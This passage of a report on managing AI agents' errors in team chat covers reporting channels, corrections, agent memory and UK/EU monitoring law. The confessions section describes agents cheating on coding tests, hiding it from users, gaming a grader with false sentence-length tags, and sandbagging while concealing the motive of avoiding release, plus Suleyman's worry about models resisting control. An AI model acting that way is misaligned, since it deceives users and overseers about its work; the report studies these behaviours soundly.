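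A correction may need one version for people, who benefit from seeing what went wrong, and another for agents, which may be better off without instructions for repeating the error. For example, a team could say in the channel that a check was disabled and keep the code that disabled it somewhere its agents don't look. This is still a guess, and Vaid recommends testing whether removing rejected cheats from a shared record stops them from spreading.

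Most office mistakes are also less tempting to copy than these cheats. The agents in these experiments couldn't pass their test honestly, whereas an agent can produce a correct sales total without breaking any rules. An agent might still reuse a colleague's query that counts cancelled orders because it found that query first. These experiments don't measure how often that happens.

### Rewarding a model for admitting what it did

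Agents that cheat don't always admit it to their users. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined 467 cases in which an agent cheated on a programming task. In 97% of them, two AI judges agreed that the agent's reasoning showed it had recognized the conflict between the test and the specification. Models varied widely in how often they then told the user.

In December 2025, OpenAI described a way of training models to be more forthcoming. After answering a user, the model gets a separate request for a "confession", in which it lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. During training, the confession earns a reward only for honesty. An admission doesn't reduce the reward for the original answer, even if the model got that reward by cheating.

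*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why rewarding honest confessions might work. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming problem and a 50% chance of fooling the grader. Cheating then earns more reward than an honest attempt. But the model can easily show how it cheated, and a judge can easily check that. As long as an honest confession convinces the judge more than half of the time, it earns more reward than a denial that works half of the time.

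OpenAI tried this on a version of GPT-5 Thinking, using tests designed to provoke bad behavior. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That appears to be a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so the share of violations it failed to confess would be higher. It would be about 9% if the model misbehaved in half of the cases, and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them.

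Another experiment used a grader that was bad at counting. The model had to alternate between sentences of 12 and 18 words, and learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length. The same grader judged the model's confessions, yet these became more honest during training, and by the end the model admitted nearly all of its violations.

Confessions don't stop a model from cheating, and they work worst when the model hasn't realized it made a mistake. The agent that posted the $4.8 million figure didn't know the rule about cancelled orders, so it couldn't have confessed to the mistake. At best, its list of uncertainties might have mentioned that "sales" could mean two totals, which would have been enough for the analyst.

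A model may give an incomplete confession even when it fails on purpose. On one test of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, Barak and colleagues found that confessions seemed to get worse with training. The model mostly admitted giving wrong answers, but not that it was trying to avoid a high score that would stop its developers from releasing it. *Split Personality Training* (2026) raises the concern that confession training could in theory make a model's ordinary work worse, because it changes the same weights the model uses for that work.

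Like blameless postmortems and NASA's aviation reports, the method separates reporting from punishment. A model that loses reward for admitting an error can learn to leave errors out of its reports, just as an engineer who fears a reprimand might.

But aviation's protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, whereas a model in training can cheat on purpose, keep the reward and earn another for confessing. A confession also only lists the instructions the model broke, so someone else has to find the cause and fix it, which is the main work of a postmortem. The promise of no penalty applies only to the model's reward in training, so if Dana's agent confesses to making up a number, Dana can and should stop using the number.

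### Anthropic's ban on abuse and Suleyman's objection

People sometimes criticize an agent without trying to correct it. Since 12 November 2026, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has prohibited "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models", a change that Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced on 8 October. The policy also covers people who use other companies' products built on Claude, so it can apply to employees who insult an agent in their team's chat.

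Anthropic says its rule against abusive or cruel behavior toward Claude is for extreme cases in which users are repeatedly cruel "with no discernible purpose", according to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*. The rule doesn't cover ordinary frustration, pushback, dark themes in fiction or model testing, so an engineering lead can tell an agent to "stop talking" without breaking it. Sood (2026) explains in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* that the rule is enforced mainly through Claude's ability to end the conversation. Anthropic can also suspend the accounts of people who break its usage policy.

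The company is cautious because it doesn't know whether Claude is a moral patient, a being whose interests matter for their own sake. It says so in Claude's constitution, the document it uses to shape the model's values and behavior, and considers the question serious enough to justify some work on its models' welfare.

Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, thinks this is dangerous. In *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026), published three weeks before Anthropic announced the ban, he argues that AI systems don't feel or suffer and that consciousness probably depends on biology. He also calls Anthropic's reasoning circular because the company trains Claude on a document that treats Claude's moral status as uncertain, so Claude's expressions of uncertainty come from that training and aren't evidence of an inner life.

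Suleyman's greatest concern is that a very capable system trained to believe it may have rights would act as though it deserved certain freedoms, and that people might then be unable to control it. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* reports that an interviewer asked him after the ban whether Microsoft would ever protect its models in a similar way, and he answered, "No. Not while I'm around."

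His argument about control mainly concerns what developers teach models about themselves. It applies less directly to a rule about what users may type, although a model that ends conversations because of abuse might reinforce the behavior he worries about. Anthropic's uncertainty isn't a reason to hide an agent's mistakes, since the ban still lets people correct the agent in front of the whole company.

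The ban may also do little about pile-ons. If ten colleagues each post one insult under a wrong sales total, none of them has been cruel repeatedly. But the insults would make it harder for the agent and other readers to find the right figure in the thread, and Dana, who asked for the total, would have to read them.

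## Which errors and corrections belong in which channel?

The company could spare Dana many of those insults by deciding in advance where corrections go and who handles them. Companies that make or run agents already have rules about where people can use them, but these rules differ widely, and most cover the agent's ordinary work rather than its mistakes.

### Five rules in use

Shopify has the simplest rule, which is that River works only in public. River's median session lasts 19 minutes and includes 50 tool calls, so few colleagues will follow one from start to finish. Shopify expects them to join when they see a link or someone asks for them. Because the rule doesn't allow private conversations, an employee with a question about their own pay would have to use another tool or ask a person.

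Anthropic's *Good habits for working with Claude Tag* describes a channel with only one employee and the agent, a middle option between public channels and the direct messages that Anthropic recommends for personal matters. Like a team channel, it has its own memory, and the employee can invite a colleague later. A beginner could practice there without colleagues watching.

Direct messages with Claude Tag hide less than they seem to. Anthropic explains that when an employee sends the agent a direct message, it works through that employee's own accounts, and most of what it does in other systems appears as the employee's work. In a channel, it uses its own accounts. So if Dana makes a request in a direct message and the agent changes the wrong customer record, the change could appear under Dana's name.

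For Team Agent, Google used the "#NoAgent" tag and kept one-to-one conversations out of group work. One employee whom Qadri and colleagues interviewed found this separation made the agent less useful. The employee wanted to tell the agent things in private that would guide what it did in the group, as people do with a good program manager.

Leena AI's *Group Chat Agent for Slack* describes the company's agent for answering employees' questions, for instance about leave. The agent answers general questions in the channel and sends personal answers by direct message, leaving only a short notice in the channel. The example notice names the employee, and the question stays in the channel too. If Priya asks there how much sick leave she has left, other people in the channel can see what she asked about, even though the answer is private.

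Viktor, an agent for Slack and Microsoft Teams, has a preview setting for channels shared with other companies, according to Viktor's *How to Control What Your AI Employee Can See and Do (2026)*. With this setting, Viktor posts a draft only after the person who asked for it presses "Post". Elsewhere, a company can require approval for particular actions, such as sending an email.

The table applies each rule to two errors, the $4.8 million sales figure and an answer that reveals someone's salary.

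| Rule | Who could catch the wrong figure | Who would see the salary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public channels only (River) | Everyone in the channel | Everyone in the channel |
| Public unless personal (Claude Tag) | Everyone in the channel, if Dana asks there | One person, if that person asks in a direct message |
| One-to-one talk kept separate (Team Agent) | Everyone in the channel, if Dana asks there | One person, if that person asks in a direct message |
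| Personal answers redirected (Leena AI) | Everyone in the channel | One person, if the software recognizes the answer as personal |
| Preview before posting (Viktor) | Dana first, then everyone in the channel | The person who asked, who can stop the post |

A preview would probably not have stopped the sales figure, because Dana had no reason to doubt it. But it could easily stop the salary, which anyone would recognize as private. No single default handles both errors well, so a company needs a way to tell them apart.

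### When does private reporting beat public reporting?

Where people report an agent's errors can affect how many repeat errors are avoided. Suppose employees notice 100 errors by an agent in a year. If the company asks for private reports, they report 90 errors, and one person reads each report. If it asks for public reports, they report only 50, because some don't want colleagues to know, but twelve people read each report. For each report they read, people avoid an average of 0.1 repeat errors.

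On these numbers, public reporting avoids far more repeat errors (50 × 12 × 0.1 = 60) than private reporting does (90 × 1 × 0.1 = 9).

Now suppose that ten of the 100 errors are serious, and that each unreported one does as much harm as 20 repeat errors. If people report serious errors as often as the others, one goes unreported with private reporting and five with public reporting. The totals become 9 − 20 = −11 for private reporting and 60 − 100 = −40 for public reporting, so private reporting is now better.

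A company can also collect reports privately and then publish a summary without names. That keeps the 90 reports and reaches all twelve readers.

| How people report | Repeat errors avoided | Serious errors missed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Privately | 9 | 1 | −11 |
| Publicly | 60 | 5 | −40 |
| Privately, with a nameless public summary | 108 | 1 | 88 |

All these inputs are invented. Studies of hospitals, factories and freelancers suggest that people hold back when others are watching, but they don't show that reporting would fall from 90% to 50%. It is therefore worth checking how far each input would have to change before public reporting beats private reporting again.

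| Assumption | Value in the model | Public reporting wins if the value is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm from a missed serious error | 20 | Below 12.75 |
| Share of errors people report publicly | 50% | Above about 59% |
| Readers of each public report | 12 | 18 or more |
| Serious errors that public reporting misses | 5 | 3 or fewer |

None of these changes is large, and the last one is especially uncertain. People might report a deleted database more readily than a wrong total because a deletion is harder to hide, or less readily because they have more to lose. A team where people admit mistakes easily may well be better off reporting in public.

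Automatic logging also helps the public channel. If logs caught half of the unreported serious errors in time to prevent the harm, the private total would rise to −1 and the public total to 10. The public total exceeds the private one once logs catch about 36% of these errors. But logs would have missed the cancelled orders, so the benefit depends on which kinds of serious errors the agent makes.

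The nameless summary has the highest total in all of these variations, but it has weaknesses. If people fear that colleagues will recognize them and so report only 70% of errors, the total falls from 88 to 24. If they report 90% but a short summary teaches readers only half as much, it falls to 34. Both problems together reduce it to −18, slightly worse than private reporting alone. Someone also has to write the summary, and the same error may happen again before the summary appears.

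The model covers errors that somebody has already noticed. It isn't a reason to hide the agent's answers, so a team can keep the agent's work in a public channel and still let people report errors privately.

### Five tests for a single error

The model describes errors as a group, but the analyst has to decide what to do about a single error. Five tests can help, assuming the company has a private way to report errors and doesn't punish people for using it.

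| Test | What it decides |
| --- | --- |
| Does the output contain personal or security data? | Whether anyone may repeat it. If it does, remove it and leave the data out of later messages. |
| Who relied on the output? | Who gets the notice. If nobody knows, post the notice wherever the output appeared. |
| How soon could someone act on it? | How long the notice can wait. If the answer is minutes, post it before working out the right answer. |
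| Could the same error happen to someone else? | Whether to publish a rule or a short summary. |
| Does the error expose a person? | Who posts the correction and how they word it. Any criticism of the person stays private. |

The test for personal or security data comes first because people can't unread a message. Urgency comes before sparing anyone embarrassment, so if a colleague is about to present the slide, the analyst shouldn't wait for Dana to reply.

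Embarrassment is rarely a good reason to withhold a notice, because the notice doesn't have to mention the person. It is a better reason to change who posts the correction. If nobody relied on an error and nobody is likely to repeat it, as with a misspelled heading, the agent can edit its message without posting a notice.

### Six cases

The table shows what the tests recommend for six errors.

| Error | At once | Afterwards |
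| --- | --- | --- |
| A wrong sales figure is already on a slide | Public notice | Correction from Dana or the analyst, and a public rule about cancelled orders |
| The agent posts a colleague's salary | Remove it, tell the colleague privately, and post a notice without the salary or the name | Nameless summary of how the agent got access |
| A new employee's vague request gets a useless answer | Private suggestion | A good example for everyone, without the original request |
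| The agent recommends a risky change to who can access data | Public warning not to follow the advice | Private repair, then a postmortem |
| The agent gives one analyst a wrong revenue figure in a direct message | Correction in that conversation | Public rule about refunds, without the analyst's name |
| The agent fills a shared document with mistaken comments | Public instruction to stop, and a pause if it continues | Changed settings and a note to people who saw the comments |

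The notice that the sales figure is wrong can go out before the correction. The analyst wants to let Dana post the correction, but the colleague with the slide can't wait. So the analyst can immediately write, "Please don't use the third-quarter figure above. It includes cancelled orders." Dana can follow up with the correct figure, $4.2 million. If Dana hasn't replied within an hour, the analyst can post it.

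A disclosed salary is harder to deal with. Suppose someone asks Claude Tag for a hiring budget and its answer includes the salary of Omar, a designer. Deleting the message keeps it from colleagues who haven't read it yet, but it stays in the agent's transcript. According to Anthropic's *Data lifecycle and deletion*, no control deletes the transcript of a single thread. One of the company's Owners can delete all the agent's data for that channel, including its memory and scheduled tasks. For anything the controls don't cover, the company has to contact Anthropic.

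Somebody should also check whether the agent saved the salary in its notes. If it's in the workspace notes, making the channel private won't help, because the agent can still read those notes in other channels. Even after someone tells the agent to forget a note, Anthropic keeps earlier versions of the memory. An Owner can limit how long transcripts last by having inactive sessions deleted automatically, but the shortest setting is 30 days.

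Omar should hear about the leak from a person before reading about it in the channel. The person who handles privacy for the company also needs to know, and can decide whether the law requires a report to the regulator. The public notice could read:

> The agent posted personal information here at 10:15, and we've deleted the message. Please don't repeat the information, and delete any copies. Please send questions directly to Lee, who is handling this.

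This notice is useful even though it draws some attention to the leak, because someone may already have copied the budget into another document. If only two people had seen the message, contacting them directly would be better.

The new employee's request is the opposite case. Suppose Maya, who started last week, asks the agent in the sales channel, "How are we doing?" and gets a page of irrelevant figures. Nobody uses the figures, so a correction isn't urgent, but a public one could embarrass Maya, whose name is at the top of the thread. A colleague could privately suggest asking for "completed sales this month, compared with last month". If Maya posts that request in the channel, everyone can see an example that works without anyone publicly criticizing her first attempt.

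Risky advice needs a quick warning. If the agent tells people to fix a login problem by opening a customer database to the whole company, the first person to doubt the advice should write, "Please don't follow the steps above yet. We're checking them." If the advice turns out to be right, people have lost only a few minutes. If someone has already followed it, the team should keep the details of what is exposed private until it has closed the access, much as curl keeps reports of serious flaws private until it has a fix.

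The mistaken comments are based on a real case at Google, described by an employee whom Qadri and colleagues interviewed. Team Agent had left many comments in the team's documents, often because it mistook an older version of a document for a contradiction. Developers received notifications the next morning and lost time checking the comments. The people who maintain such an agent may not notice the problem, because each comment looks like ordinary work. A public "stop" is appropriate because everyone who received the notifications needs to know they can ignore them.

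### What to write, and who answers

A good notice identifies which output is wrong, what people should do now, who is handling the error, and when to expect an update. It doesn't need to name who made the request or who missed the error. People can add the right answer when they have it. If the notice credits someone, it should be the person who found the mistake.

Each channel needs one named responder for agent errors, because when nobody has the job, people assume that somebody else is dealing with the problem. The channel description could name the responder, and colleagues could take turns each week. The responder has to make sure that someone posts the notice, finds the right answer and tells the agent, but doesn't have to fix every error personally.

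Anthropic suggests marking finished threads with a check mark. On a correction, only the responder should add it, not the agent, because Google's employees took Team Agent's reactions to mean that someone was helping.

Limiting replies to a correction can prevent pile-ons. One colleague can confirm the correction. This may also help other agents, because a second warning further reduced copying in Vaid's experiments on cheating. After that, people should reply only to add a new fact, such as another document that contains the wrong figure. The responder can ask people to send other comments by direct message.

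The number is arbitrary, and a team could reasonably allow two or three confirmations. But the limit must never stop someone from saying that the correction is wrong. That matters most when several people have copied the same outdated slide and the analyst is the only one who has checked the database.

The responder can publish a short monthly summary of the errors people reported privately. The "lessons & missteps" section of the weekly reports that Anthropic describes is a reasonable model. Because people in a small team can easily guess who made an error, the responder could combine several similar errors or wait until a second person reports the same problem. The responder should check with the person involved before publishing an error that only they could have made.

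### Who may change what the agent remembers

One Google employee compared Team Agent to an intern taking instructions from nine people. The employee could get the agent to agree to respond less often, but had no idea where it had saved the instruction. If anyone can teach an agent a rule but nobody can look up the rule afterwards, colleagues may unknowingly give the agent conflicting rules.

Anyone in the channel should be able to change the agent's memory of harmless preferences, such as the length of replies. Definitions of terms such as "sales" or "revenue" need an owner, here someone in finance. These definitions fit well in Claude Tag's channel instructions, which take priority over its memory. Members can edit the instructions unless an administrator restricts editing, so the company could allow only the finance owner to make changes and let everyone else suggest them.

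Rules that affect many channels deserve more care. In Claude Tag, only an Owner can add standing instructions for the whole workspace, but a remark in any public channel can end up in the workspace notes, so the finance owner should review those notes regularly. After any correction, the responder can ask the agent what it has saved and then repeat the original request to see whether the answer changes.

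A written note isn't enough to prevent some errors. Anthropic distinguishes between written guidance for the agent and a required check that blocks a change until the check passes. By the same logic, a sales table that excludes cancelled orders is safer than a note reminding the agent to exclude them, and it would also protect people who add up the sales by hand.

### What to measure

The most useful measure is how often errors with the same cause recur per 1,000 agent tasks. The number of reports is less useful on its own because it also depends on how open people are about errors. The responder could also record the time between someone spotting an error and the notice being posted, and how many replies to a correction add nothing new.

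A company can estimate the share of errors people report by checking a random sample of answers. Suppose someone in finance checks 50 answers a month for three months and finds 20 errors, of which people had reported eight, or 40%. That is well below the 59% at which public reporting does better in the model. But perhaps nobody had noticed the other 12. The responder could privately ask the people who received those answers whether they had seen anything wrong. If most of them hadn't, the team needs better checking, and changing where people report errors won't help much.

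It is also worth watching whether people stop using the agent after a public correction. A team total is enough for this. Counting errors by employee would discourage reporting and could cause legal problems in some countries.

### Legal limits in the UK and the EU

A company that reads chat messages to find agent errors may be monitoring its staff, even if it only wants to improve the agent. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), counts the chat functions of collaboration tools as messages. According to the ICO's *Specific data protection considerations for different ways or methods of monitoring workers*, an employer planning to monitor messages must have a clear purpose, tell workers that purpose, and complete a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks and how to reduce them. If the employer may read messages in exceptional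 circumstances, it must have a clear policy and tell workers in advance. The ICO is reviewing this guidance because of a change in the law.

Asking employees to agree usually isn't enough. Google had every member of a team sign a consent form before Team Agent joined, but one employee still felt that the agent had been "thrust upon us". The ICO's *Data protection and monitoring workers* explains that consent is rarely valid at work because employees may feel they can't refuse. An employer would more likely have to rely on its legitimate interests, which means showing that the monitoring has a real purpose, that it is necessary for that purpose, and that workers' interests don't outweigh the employer's. If the employer can work out what to fix by counting errors by type, it would struggle to show that it also needs to count them by employee.

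Pressure to post in public channels may fall outside the UK's monitoring rules, as UC Today argues, because employees still choose where to write. That argument is less convincing once an employer analyzes who posts what. The UK government's *Make Work Pay* (2026), a consultation on workplace monitoring, defines monitoring technologies as digital tools that employers use to collect, track or analyze information about workers, including their communications. Software that calculates each manager's share of public messages seems to fit that definition.

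The consultation ran from 8 July to 30 September 2026 and put forward three options: a code of practice, a legal duty to consult and negotiate with workers' representatives, and non-binding guidance. Under the first option, an employee who won a related case could receive up to 25% more compensation if the employer had unreasonably ignored the code. The consultation doesn't change the law, and the government said it might do nothing. *UK considers future of using workplace monitoring tools* (Hodge, 2026) reports that the government was still considering its approach in early December.

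The employment law firm Littler's *UK government consults workplace monitoring technologies* points out that the EU, by contrast, already has a general law on AI. That law, the AI Act, classes systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behavior as high-risk. It requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. An agent that adds up sales probably isn't high-risk, but one that scores employees on the quality of their requests might be. The European Commission proposed in 2025 to delay the high-risk rules, so employers need to check which dates apply.

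In both places, a short notice to staff is a sensible start. It could list the channels the agent reads, how long the company and its supplier keep the transcripts, who can open them, and what the company counts. It should also state the purpose of the error reports, because UK law generally prevents employers from using personal data beyond the purpose for which they collected it. If a company collects error reports to improve its agent and a manager then brings one up in Dana's performance review, the company may have broken the law, and staff will probably send fewer reports afterwards.
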